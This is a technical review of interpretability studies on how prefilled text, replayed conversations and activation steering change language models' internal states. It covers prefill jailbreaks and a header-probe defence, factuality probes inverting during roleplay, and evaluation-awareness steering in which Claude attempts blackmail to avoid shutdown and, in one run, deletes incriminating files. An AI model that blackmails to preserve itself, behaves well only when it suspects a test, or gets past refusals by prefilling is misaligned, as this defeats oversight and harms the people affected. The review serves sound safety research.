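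Nanda calls the method "very cool" but does not consider it much evidence for the paper's main claims, because other theories of how language models work could also have motivated it. Training a model on ten thousand passages about honesty might make it more honest through ordinary generalisation, whatever representations it reasons with. Researchers could test whether linking the reflections to particular situations matters by training a second model on the same reflections attached to unrelated tasks.

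The removal experiment is also hard to interpret because removing a word's direction can make the model less likely to write that word, and the words it writes instead affect the rest of its reply. Nanda raises this problem about the paper's similar intervention on evaluation awareness. A model that can't easily write "honestly" may be less likely to begin a confession, even if it reasons about the situation as before.

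The fabricated-bug benchmark also relies on inserted history. Both models receive the same transcripts, so each has to report on a deception that the conversation attributes to it. The drop from 0.25 to 0.07 came mainly from cases where the model's reply made the fabrication clear to a careful reader before training and admitted it outright after training. Training therefore changed how the model continues once the inserted text ends. The benchmark doesn't test whether the trained model would plant fewer bugs when working by itself.

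## When the internal state resists the forced text and when it follows it

Two lines of research on how forced text affects a model's internal state seem to conflict, but their probes measure different things. In one, researchers make a model continue harmful instructions, and a probe of its activations still classifies the text as harmful thousands of tokens later. In the other, they replay a conversation in which the model claims to be conscious, and a probe that had classified such claims as false starts to classify them as true. Other evidence shows that a model's disposition to refuse can fade even while its activations still register harm.

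### A second assistant header

Models trained to refuse harmful requests usually do so in the first few words of a reply, so an attacker can often avoid the refusal by writing, or "prefilling", those words for the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that prefilling the first 25 tokens of a harmful reply cut refusals on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from about 100% to below 10%. Even Claude Sonnet 4, one of the more robust models, refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 prefilled tokens.

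Partway through a reply, their defence copies the text so far into a separate branch, adds the assistant header again as if a new turn were starting, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If the branch contains a refusal, the software stops the reply. Otherwise it discards the branch and the original reply continues. With this defence, Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens.

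Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, reran the defence on other models. Their short prefill was a sentence promising detailed instructions, followed by the number 1, and their long one was 500 tokens of a harmful answer. They used StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, and the table gives the percentage of these requests that led to harmful text.

| Model | No prefill | Short prefill | Long prefill | Long prefill, then a new header |
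|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 65.2 | 90.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.0 | 82.7 | 92.3 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 77.3 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 67.7 | 90.7 | 14.7 |

The counterfactual output (first column) and the continuation after release (third column) differ almost as much as possible. With a new header, the models return most of the way to their unforced behaviour, although Qwen3-8B still produces harmful text far more often than it would have without the prefill.

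### Reading the header with a probe

Zhang and colleagues also built a version that needs no extra text. It inserts the header, records the activation at one header token, and applies a linear probe that separates harmful replies from harmless ones.

To train the probe, the researchers collected about 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, cut each reply to 500 tokens, and inserted a header every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 training examples at many points in the replies. On validation data, the probes were over 99.5% accurate across several model families. Probes on the last written token did consistently worse. In a two-dimensional plot of activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the harmful and harmless cases moved apart at the header as the reply got longer, but became more mixed at the last written token.

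The header is a useful place to read activations because its tokens are the same in every conversation, so differences between their activations can come only from the context. The activation at the last written token also represents that particular token and helps predict the next word, which adds variation unrelated to harm. But an inserted newline is just as constant and gave a weaker signal than the header tokens. Zhang and colleagues attribute the header's advantage to safety training, in which models repeatedly learn to begin refusals immediately after it. The word "assistant" inside the header was often the best token to read.

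The next table compares defences on Gemma-2-9B after a 500-token harmful prefill. The last two are separate models that read only the text.

| Defence | Refused or flagged on AdvBench |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Training the model to refuse in mid-reply | 58.1% |
| New header, then a short continuation | 90.8% |
| New header, then a probe | 100.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 99.6% |

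The probe stayed near 100% at depths up to 2,500 tokens. It might have learned one model's style, though, because the harmful training replies and the harmful test prefills all came from a GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave. But Yang, Zhao and Li took their long prefills from a different model, a Gemma 3 variant altered not to refuse, and the original probes for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B still kept harmful output between 0% and 2.5%.

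They found more false alarms on newer models, for which they had to train new probes. With the probe running, Gemma 4 refused 60.4% of the harmless but sensitive-sounding questions in the XSTest benchmark according to one AI judge, and 12.8% according to another. Without any defence, the rates were 12.0% and 9.2% respectively. Most of the apparent problem therefore depends on what the judge counts as a refusal.

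### A new judgement or the original reply

The results suggest that the header probe detects the model's evaluation of the text currently in its context. This explanation is simpler and fits the results better than the idea that the probe recovers the refusal a harmful request would normally have produced without the prefill.

Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless cases were mixed together at the start and separated as more of the reply became visible, although their two-dimensional plot may hide differences that exist in the full activations. A probe for the counterfactual output should show the opposite pattern. It should work well at the original header, which already determines how the unforced reply would begin, and further forced text should not help it. The guard models also did nearly as well as the study's probe without access to the model's activations, so the text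 alone contains almost everything needed for this classification.

The probe also flags harmful prefills in models that are unlikely to refuse. A DeepSeek model often failed to refuse after a new header, yet the probe flagged nearly all the harmful prefills. When the researchers fine-tuned two other models on harmful replies to erase their refusals, the probe still flagged about 90% of harmful prefills in Gemma 2 and nearly 100% in Llama 2. If the probe were forecasting the reply, its predictions should have changed as the models became more willing to comply.

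Jailbreak prompts are an even clearer case because the attacker changes only the user's request and none of the reply is forced. The harmful text is therefore the model's actual output for that prompt, but the probe still flags it. This reduced the average success rate of four such attacks on Gemma-2-9B from over 50% to 2%.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations directly by giving a model a harmless request, such as one for a bread recipe, and prefilling its response with instructions for making a weapon. Without the prefill, the model would have given the recipe, so if the probe at the new header signals harm, its output reflects the forced text. Pairing a harmful request with a harmless prefill would show how much the original request contributes to the probe's output.

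When the model writes a short continuation after a new header, the request is still in the context, so the continuation may be a second refusal of the request, a reaction to the harmful text, or both. In a Gemma 2 example, Zhang and colleagues tracked seven internal features linked to refusal, which were barely active during the harmful text and became strongly active at the inserted header. This pattern fits a refusal computed at the header better than one that stayed active throughout, but it is only one example, and the tool that identified the features was built for the base version of the model.

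### Harm stays readable while refusal fades

Yang, Zhao and Li measured the recognition of harm separately from the disposition to refuse. They made one list of refusal words, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and another of harm words, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". They used the J-lens to find the directions for the words on each list, then measured how strongly activations pointed along them. Zero on their scale is the average for harmless requests and replies.

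When the request was harmful, the refusal and harm signals were both high at the assistant header, and both weakened as the model read the prefill. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had fallen to the level of harmless conversations, while the harm signal stayed above that level and was still detectable as the model began writing freely. The refusal signal was stronger during the continuation in attacks that failed than in attacks that succeeded.

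The refusal signal is closer than the harm signal to what the model would have said without the prefill, and it follows the forced text. Someone who read only the harm signal at that point would conclude that the model had resisted the prefill, even though the refusal that usually accompanies that signal had disappeared.

The attack may not cause all of the fading. "Sorry" is a likely word at the start of a refusal but unlikely in the middle of almost any reply, so the signal from a list of such words may weaken with depth even when the model is refusing. Comparing the prefilled replies with the models' own refusals at the same depth would show how much of the fading is due to the forced text.

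### Reading at a forced "I"

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains a more direct comparison of reading positions, using four versions of a model from successive stages of training:

- a normal version
- one fine-tuned on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks
- one that then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning
- one with further safety training, which only partly removed the resulting misbehaviour

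Gurnee and colleagues gave each version 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half included a test that the code had to pass. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared in the top ten of the J-lens list in the middle layers. They took this count at the colon after "Assistant", at the word "I" when they forced the reply to begin with it, and as an average over the first 20 tokens of the model's own reply.

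The signal was strongest at the forced "I". On a request for a credit-card number validator, the normal version's list at that word contained words like "code" and "request", while the other three versions' lists had "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" near the top. Across all the prompts, the normal version's lists contained essentially none of the deception words.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the signal may be strongest at "I" because the model has tied the disposition to its own identity. The result could also come from how they compare positions. They average over 20 tokens, many of which only set up a code block or name a variable, so a brief strong signal would look weak. They could check this by reading the signal only at the first token of each unforced reply, or only where the model writes "I" without being forced to.

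The reading is strongest at the forced word "I", but the reading at the colon before it may better show what the model would have said, because the forcing cannot affect it. At "I", the model has already begun a sentence about itself, which it might not have done if left alone when someone asked for code. The reading there is therefore useful for finding out whether a model has a hidden disposition, but less useful for predicting its reply to a particular prompt.

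The second version already had a substantial signal at "I" before the model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. So the words may reflect what the model had learned from the documents about cheating rather than a plan to cheat on the current prompt.

### How a factuality direction inverts

The evidence that internal states can follow forced text comes mainly from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, inserted "Yes" as the model's answer, and recorded the activation at that word, then did the same with "No". Forcing both answers let them compare how the model represents the answer it would give and the one it would not.

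They trained a linear probe on generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. Let φ(q, a) be the probe's score for answer a to question q, a⁺ the factual answer and a⁻ the non-factual one. The margin over a set of questions is

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

The margin is positive when the probe scores the factual answers higher overall than the false ones, and negative when it scores them lower. In this invented example, the researchers count "No" as the factual answer to both questions.

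| Question | No, before | Yes, before | Difference | No, after | Yes, after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you experience qualia (conscious sensations)? | 2.0 | −1.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Do you feel pain? | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Margin | | | 5.5 | | | −1.5 |

The margin has inverted, although only one of the two questions did. The margin is also unaffected by any shift that changes both answers' scores equally. If all four scores after the conversation were 3 lower, the probe would classify every answer as false, but the margin would still be −1.5. Something like this happened in the conversation about consciousness, where all the answers moved somewhat towards the non-factual side. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also plotted the two kinds of answer separately, and the inversion was still clear.

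The researchers tested two main conversations. In one, taken from earlier research with a different model, the assistant comes to describe itself as conscious. In the other, written by Gemini, the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The researchers replayed both to Gemma as if it had produced the assistant's turns. The margin for questions about each conversation's topic went from positive to negative, while the margin for generic facts stayed roughly the same.

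### Opposite day and other controls

A probe trained only on normal answers might detect which answer the model is supposed to give rather than which one is true. The two usually coincide because developers train models to answer truthfully. Lampinen and colleagues separated them by telling Gemma that it was opposite day and giving it two examples of reversed answers. An ordinary factuality probe's scores then flipped on unrelated science questions, and an ethics probe's scores also flipped.

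They therefore trained a new probe on questions from both normal conversations and opposite day, labelling each answer by whether it was really true, so the probe had to work regardless of the instruction to answer backwards. It still inverted on the topics of the two replayed conversations, so it was not simply tracking the expected answer as the first probe did. But opposite day reverses every answer by an explicit rule, whereas a roleplay changes only some answers and has no such rule, so a probe that handles one kind of reversal can still fail on the other.

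The model's own answers changed along with the probe. The table gives the percentage of questions that Gemma answered factually in each context.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
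| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0.0 |

On the conversation's topic, the probe matched what Gemma would say next and no longer matched what it would have said without the conversation. It is debatable whether denying consciousness is the factual answer. This is one reason the researchers included the chakras conversation, where the answers should be less ambiguous.

When Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma nearly the same user messages about consciousness and let it write its own replies, the margin inverted in a similar way. The fact that Gemma did not write the forced replies therefore does not explain the change. The forced text still changed how the model represented the topic, despite any extra uncertainty it caused.

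Stories moved the margin much less than the conversations did. The science-fiction story that Gemma read in its own turn, written at the user's request and about a civilisation inside the sun, hardly moved it. A story about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious moved it more. The stories and conversations also differed in content and in how they presented their claims, so this is only rough evidence that framing matters. A cleaner test would put the same sentences into a story and into the assistant's own statements.

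The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, perhaps because the smallest model is worse at using a long context. In Qwen3 14B, the researchers could confirm only the opposite-day result. That model answered just 52.2% of the consciousness questions factually even with no conversation, so they had no reliable baseline for measuring an inversion.

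### A belief, a role or a faulty probe

There are three ways to interpret the inversion. The conversation may have changed what the model believes, it may have led the model to represent the beliefs of a character it is playing, or the probe may never have measured belief at all. (Researchers use "belief" here for whatever the model treats as true when it answers and reasons.)

If the model's belief had changed, the model should defend the claim and use it in later reasoning, and the new reading should persist when the speaker changes. Lampinen and colleagues found that the reading doesn't persist. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. In another test, they added a turn to the chakras conversation in which the user announces an evaluation and the assistant criticises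 its earlier answers. This moved the margin a long way back towards the facts, but not all the way.

If the belief belongs to the role, it should change whenever the role does, and it did. It should also change less after a story, because the model is then the author, not a character. The stable answers on generic facts also fit this interpretation, since a character who believes in chakras can still know that sound needs a medium. But they don't rule out a change in the model's own belief, because a person can change one opinion without changing the rest.

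*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested models playing historical characters. A model playing Darwin, for example, should accept that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, which is false but was widely believed in his day. The researchers compared such claims with falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. When they prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play a character, a truth probe rated the claims of the period as only slightly less false than the other falsehoods.

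The researchers also fine-tuned the model on 300 in-character answers for each persona. They put a false claim from the persona's period into the model's turn, then challenged it by saying that many experts disagree. The model defended these false claims 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true claims that the character would also have accepted. It often took back the false claim while staying in character.

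For comparison, they made another version of the model broadly misaligned by training it on harmful data. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, this training moved falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, while the persona training moved the period claims by only 0.05. The misaligned model defended false claims 56% of the time and relied on them in its answers to 82% of follow-up questions. If a real change of belief looks like this, ordinary roleplay produces a much smaller change.

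These results are hard to reconcile with a full inversion, even if both studies describe roleplay. The reading position may not explain the difference. Lampinen and colleagues read the model's answer in its own turn, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's turn but got similar results when they moved the statements into the assistant's turn.

The type of question may matter more. The true answer to "Do you experience qualia?" can depend on which character is answering, while the truth of a claim about the aether does not. This explanation works less well for the chakras conversation, in which the assistant makes claims about spiritual power as well as about itself. Another possible explanation is that the replayed conversations assert their claims at length, while a prompt describing Darwin need not mention the aether. Testing the aether claims in a long replayed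 conversation, with both probes, would help separate these explanations.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that the scores of truth probes also change for reasons unrelated to truth, as we would expect if the probe never measured belief. They tested the probes on statements that followed a related premise. For example, a claim about New York's shortest day followed the information that the city is in the northern hemisphere. The scores generally changed in response to such premises, but they often also changed when the researchers replaced the premise with an unrelated sentence or random characters. Schouten and colleagues also describe earlier criticism that a truth probe may detect how widely people hold a belief, or what a person mentioned in the text would think.

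Lampinen and colleagues found a similar fragility in a method for finding a truth direction without labelled answers. After a long conversation, its probes often did worse than chance even on generic facts. The study's main probe did not have this problem, so general fragility cannot explain why it inverted only on the conversation's topic.

Some evidence also suggests that truth probes measure more than the answer a character would give. In Sturgeon and colleagues' models, the direction separating claims the character would accept from those it would reject was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. When challenged, the model defended about 27% of claims with truth scores one standard deviation above average and 7% of those one standard deviation below. This relationship is real but too weak to support confident statements about single claims.

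The role interpretation fits the inversion best, though the probe may also be somewhat unreliable. The score seems to reflect what counts as true for the current speaker in the current conversation, which in a short, ordinary exchange is usually what the model treats as true in general. Gurnee and colleagues' finding that "fictional" appears at the assistant header during roleplay also supports this interpretation, although they studied Claude, not Gemma.

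### Why the header probe did not invert

Whether a text is harmful depends much less on the speaker than the answer to "Do you experience qualia?" does. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whichever character writes them, and each further forced sentence gives the model more evidence of the danger, which makes the header probe's task easier. In the replayed conversations, by contrast, each turn adds support for the answer that the factuality probe should reject.

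The probes were also trained differently. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on headers inserted at many depths in harmful and harmless replies, so its training data included long harmful text. Lampinen and colleagues trained theirs on short contexts and then applied it after long conversations. More varied training might make a factuality probe more reliable, but it could not correct the probe in every case if the same activation means different things in different roles.

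A new assistant header is not enough to make a model drop a role. In Lampinen and colleagues' tests, every question came in a new user turn and every answer followed a new assistant header. The margin still inverted, and the model still gave the character's answers. A new header does work against harmful prefills, probably because safety training has linked that position to refusals. No comparable training makes a model drop a character's beliefs, such as a belief in chakras, when a new turn begins.

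Neither probe is therefore enough to establish what the model would have said if its output had not been forced. After the consciousness conversation, the factuality probe favours the answer Gemma gives in character, although Gemma would usually have given the other answer without that conversation. The header probe correctly identifies a forced reply as harmful, but we can infer that the model would have refused only if we know that it normally refuses such requests. That inference could be wrong for the models fine-tuned on harmful replies, even if the probe correctly identifies the harm.

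## Steering as a test, and as another way of forcing

A probe can read harm or factuality from an activation even if the model doesn't use that information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activation and see whether the output changes. But changing the activation also forces the model, so the output may differ from anything it would produce in an ordinary run.

### What changing an activation adds to reading it

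Besides adding a direction to the activations, as in the steering experiments described so far, researchers can remove one. If w is the direction a probe uses and h is the activation, they compute

h̃ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

Removing the component along w from every activation makes the probe give every input the same score. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) used such removals on grammatical information, such as a word's part of speech. It found that a probe's success at reading a property did not mean that the model used the property to predict words. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) similarly found no correlation between how far a vector separated two classes and how well it worked for steering.

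Intervening on a model's activations does not conclusively show whether the model uses the information a probe found. The output may change because the intervention damaged unrelated information, which *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls "collateral damage". *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) removed what its probes had found about the label a model had to output, and performance did not fall. The model may hold the same information in other directions or recompute it in later layers.

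### The controls a steering test needs

The usual control for steering is to push equally hard in random directions, as Cox and colleagues did in their experiments on answers that precede reasoning. For removing information, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes a similar control, which removes the same amount of random information, and a further check that restoring the target information also restores performance.

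Vectors of equal length can still disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore matched vectors by their effect on neutral text, which they measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p log(p / p′)

Here p and p′ are a token's probabilities before and after steering. They adjusted each vector's strength until the KL was about 0.1. For scale, changing the probability of No from 0.70 to 0.50, Unsure from 0.24 to 0.35, and Yes from 0.06 to 0.15 gives a KL of 0.09.

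One vector was meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. It shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 logits on average. The table compares this vector with three sets of 320 control vectors. A control with a cosine of 1 points the same way as the real vector, and one with a cosine of 0 is at right angles to it.

| Control vectors | Spread of cosines with the real vector (standard deviation) | Effect that 5% of controls exceeded | Controls that beat the real vector |
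|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.01 | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions in the activations | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 |
| Same training pairs, with the two labels swapped at random | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 |

The real vector easily beat the random directions, but they are a weak test because nearly all are at right angles to it. The label-swapped controls are harder to beat, partly because many are close to the real vector. All four that beat it had cosines with it above 0.8. Failing this comparison therefore shows only that the test can't separate the vector from its near neighbours, not that the vector is meaningless.

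Steering with vectors for unrelated concepts tests whether an effect is specific to one concept. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS 20B with features for scheming made it more aware of being evaluated, but steering with features for sycophancy did so about as much. The first result alone would have suggested a special link between scheming and evaluation awareness. According to gentic.news, however, a replication of evaluation-awareness steering on the open-weight model GLM-5 undermines the use of unrelated vectors as a neutral baseline.

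Researchers also have to check output quality, since strong enough steering makes any model write nonsense. Discarding garbled replies helps, but steering can also make a model reason worse while its replies stay fluent. Testing the steered model on unrelated problems would be a better check.

### A model that restarts while the push continues

Models sometimes recover from steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, and steered the models towards unrelated concepts at every token they generated. The concepts came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, which often match recognisable ideas. The researchers set each feature's strength so that the model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 for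 relevance. An AI judge counted a new attempt only when the model explicitly started over.

In one example, the researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B towards the topic of body positions while it was explaining how to calculate probability. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. The judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

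The 70B model made more than one attempt in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses. In 3.8% of all steered responses, the last attempt scored higher than the first. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters made more than one attempt in at most 1.2% of responses and improved their score in fewer than 1%. The judge found no restarts in 7,892 responses without steering.

Size may not be the only reason for the difference. The researchers steered the 70B model at 41% of its depth and the others at 48% to 62%, so the 70B model had a larger share of its layers left to correct the disturbance. The measure also does not count a model's return to the topic unless the model announces it. The effect does not depend on the sparse autoencoder, since the 70B model also restarted and improved in 3.6% of 278 responses when steered with vectors made from Wikipedia articles.

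McKenzie and colleagues looked for the features involved by comparing responses paired with their own questions to the same responses shuffled among questions. They found 26 features whose activity differed between the two sets, and removed them while steering continued.

| Condition | More than one attempt | More than one attempt, with improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 identified features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
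| 26 random features removed, matched for activity | 7.9% | 4.2% |

Repeated attempts fell by 25%, which is unlikely to be due to chance in samples of this size, and removing random features did not reduce them. On 20 new questions, the rate fell from 9.6% to 5.9%, or from about 23 responses to 14, which could easily be due to chance.

Only about half of the features were more active on shuffled responses than on matched ones, and removing either half reduced restarts on the new questions, so the features do not form a simple detector of off-topic text. Some have labels such as "Hesitation and uncertainty markers". Removing those might just make the model less likely to write "wait", whether or not it still detects the problem.

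### A surviving plan or a fresh comparison

A restart might mean that the original plan for the answer survived the steering, or that the model detected a mismatch between its own text and the question. McKenzie and colleagues tested the second possibility by prefilling the same model, without steering, with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses.

The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, while steered runs on the same questions restarted in 2% to 3%. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% of restarts under steering. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and steering makes restarts rarer and less successful.

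The text after the restart is harder to explain. The researchers scored only the text that followed 447 successful restarts, using a separate relevance scale, and it averaged 54.5. When they gave the steered model an equally long on-topic opening written without steering, its continuation averaged 30.4. With no opening, it averaged 8.7. They conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement.

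Some of the other half may come from selection. The 447 cases were included because the later attempt had scored better than the first, whereas the continuations in the other two conditions were not selected for their scores. Generating fresh continuations from each restart sentence would remove this advantage.

Neither experiment rules out that a plan survived the steering. The researchers steered only the generated tokens, so the activations at the question were the same as in an ordinary run. After the restart, the model could use a plan stored there or work out an answer again from the question. The scores measure only relevance, so they don't show whether the second attempt resembles the explanation the model would have given without steering.

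### Removing the signs of a test

Interventions matter most for safety when researchers suspect that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and that he or she plans to shut the assistant down that day. "Fake" and "fictional" appear in the J-lens lists early in the prompt.

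Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 such tokens, including "scenario", "simulation" and "testing", at every position in the middle layers. They ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times. The share of runs in which the model described the situation as a test in its reasoning fell from 71% to 3%, and the number of runs with attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 (7%). In most of the other runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

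This is good evidence that the good behaviour depended partly on something these directions carry. But 7% is not an estimate of how often the model would attempt blackmail if it believed the scenario was real. Removing the directions may only have made these words harder to write, as in the reflection-training experiment, so the fall in stated awareness does not show that the model believed the emails. It also affects other things the model uses these words for, such as recognising that a claim is false.

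The unmodified runs give another reason for doubt. In about 52 of them the model did not call the situation a test, and it did not attempt blackmail in those either. If it had believed the scenario was real in all 52, and the true rate of blackmail under that belief were 7%, we would expect about four attempts, with about a 2% chance of seeing none. Either the model often recognised the test without saying so, or the intervention did more than remove that recognition.

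The blackmail comparison has no random-direction control, but an earlier experiment does. In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers steered the model away from evaluation-related directions on 100 other tempting scenarios. Misaligned actions rose from zero to at most 8–9%, depending on the direction. Steering with ten random features of equal size produced no misaligned actions. This makes it less likely that steering caused the increase by damaging the model in a general way, though some of the evaluation vectors differed in size from the random ones. On a set of financial-crime scenarios, misaligned actions stayed at zero for every direction tested.

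Behaviour under steering can be hard to interpret. In one steered run, the model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it, which is unusual in natural cases of misbehaviour. Anthropic suggests that steering may have led the model to take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have impaired its reasoning.

The result also doesn't hold for every model. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua notes that similarly steering Claude Opus 4.5 reduced its stated awareness of being tested but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. Hua tentatively suggests that different training made the model rely less on thoughts of being tested. Hua would like to see stated awareness reduced to zero, to be more confident that unstated awareness had gone too. A commenter replies that the steering might only make the model less willing to mention its awareness. Stated awareness is higher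 in the newer Claude Sonnet 5 than in its predecessors, but Anthropic reports "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

### One vector, opposite effects

The same vector can push a model towards Yes in one conversation and towards No in another. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that predicted whether Gemma 3 would answer Yes to a factual question, just before it answered. In an empty context, steering along this direction made Yes more likely, as intended. After the replayed conversation about chakras, it made No more likely on questions about chakras. After the conversation about consciousness, steering still worked roughly as intended.

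For a small push, the change in an output score s is approximately

Δs ≈ α v·g(h)

where v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and g(h) gives the slope of the score in every direction at the current activation h. Nothing requires that slope to stay the same when the context changes h. Suppose, as an invented example, that later layers compute the score for Yes as r × t, where t represents how true the claim is and r is 1 in an ordinary conversation but −1 in a role that reverses the answers. Raising t by 2 raises the score by 2 in the ordinary conversation and lowers it by 2 in the role.

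Lampinen and colleagues have not established whether anything like this happens in Gemma. They also steered with a direction taken from the position before the answer, but the inversion appeared in a factuality probe applied to the answer itself, so the experiment does not test whether that inversion affects behaviour.

A vector's effect can differ even between similar questions. Luo and colleagues' vector worked well on average, but it moved at least 7 of 128 test items the wrong way by 1.5 logits or more. A vector tested only on short prompts could therefore mislead researchers after a long prefill.

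### States that no prompt produces

Steering can produce activations that no text could, unlike a prefill, which consists of words the model could in principle have written. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the risk of "hidden pathways", parts of a network that are inactive in natural runs but influence behaviour under an intervention. For example, a unit might respond only when some quantity exceeds 5. If ordinary prompts never raise that quantity above 3 but steering raises it to 7, the resulting behaviour involves a unit that is normally inactive.

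Smaller pushes reduce this risk but don't remove it, because natural activations may lie along a curve. If they form a circle, a straight line between two of them runs inside the circle, where no natural activation lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) therefore compares ordinary straight-line steering with a method that follows the curve. Following the curve keeps each altered activation among the natural ones, although the current prompt might never produce it.

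The effects of steering also build up as the model writes, because each steered token becomes part of the context for the next. McKenzie and colleagues separated the influence of the steered text from that of the ongoing steering by running the text through an unsteered model.

Researchers can also look for the same relationship in unaltered runs. Anthropic sampled ten responses to each of the 100 tempting scenarios from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Among responses that never mentioned a test, the activity of four evaluation-related features predicted misbehavior only slightly better than chance. So steering along such features can change what the model does, but their natural variation explains little of why it misbehaves in some runs and not others.

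## How a model checks a past output against what it had planned

When researchers insert a word into a model's output and then ask the model whether it intended that word, the model could answer either by recomputing what it would have produced or by retrieving a state stored before the word appeared.

Two experiments, one on Claude models and one on Llama-3.1-70B, have tested whether models use the stored state by changing it and leaving the text alone. (A model can also catch a prefill from surface flaws, without using either method. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a model pointed to missing spaces after punctuation.)

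### Making a forced word look intended

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic showed Claude models a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word it brought to mind. Lindsey then prefilled an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's whole reply. In the next turn, the user asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually answered, correctly, that they hadn't meant to say it.

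Lindsey then repeated the test with concept injection, adding a vector for "bread" to the activations at the sentence's tokens, which come before the forced word. The vector was the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" minus the average for 100 other words. The visible text stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 now tended to say it had chosen the word, and it made up reasons why the word had come to mind. In one case the reason was so strange that the model backed away from it.

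To measure the effect, Lindsey used 50 random pairs of sentences and forced words, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each response claimed or disowned the word. Three controls make the result more convincing:

- Injecting the concept of some other random word tested whether any disturbance would do. The drop in apologies depended on injecting the concept that matched the forced word.
- Asking the model to copy out the sentence under injection tested whether the vector had simply overwritten the text.
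- Injecting the matching concept into the user's follow-up question, after the forced word, did not produce a similar drop in apologies. Having bread on its mind while answering was not enough to make the model accept the word.

The injection worked best slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1's layers and had no effect at about two-thirds of the model's depth. An injection changes keys and values only in the layers above it, so the model probably attends to the sentence in layers between these two depths.

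The failure at two-thirds depth is also evidence against full recomputation. In another experiment, Lindsey injected concepts at that depth, made the same request for a word, and let the model answer freely. The model often named the injected concept, so an injection there can change what it would say without changing what it later claims to have meant. If the model had worked through the question again, it should have arrived at "bread" and accepted it, unless too few layers remained to use the result.

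Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest drop in apologies, and many other Claude models showed some drop. The smaller drops are less certain because Lindsey reported each model's best result across all the layers and injection strengths tested. With 50 trials, the standard error of an apology rate can be 7 percentage points, so the best of many results may show a drop even if the injection has no effect.

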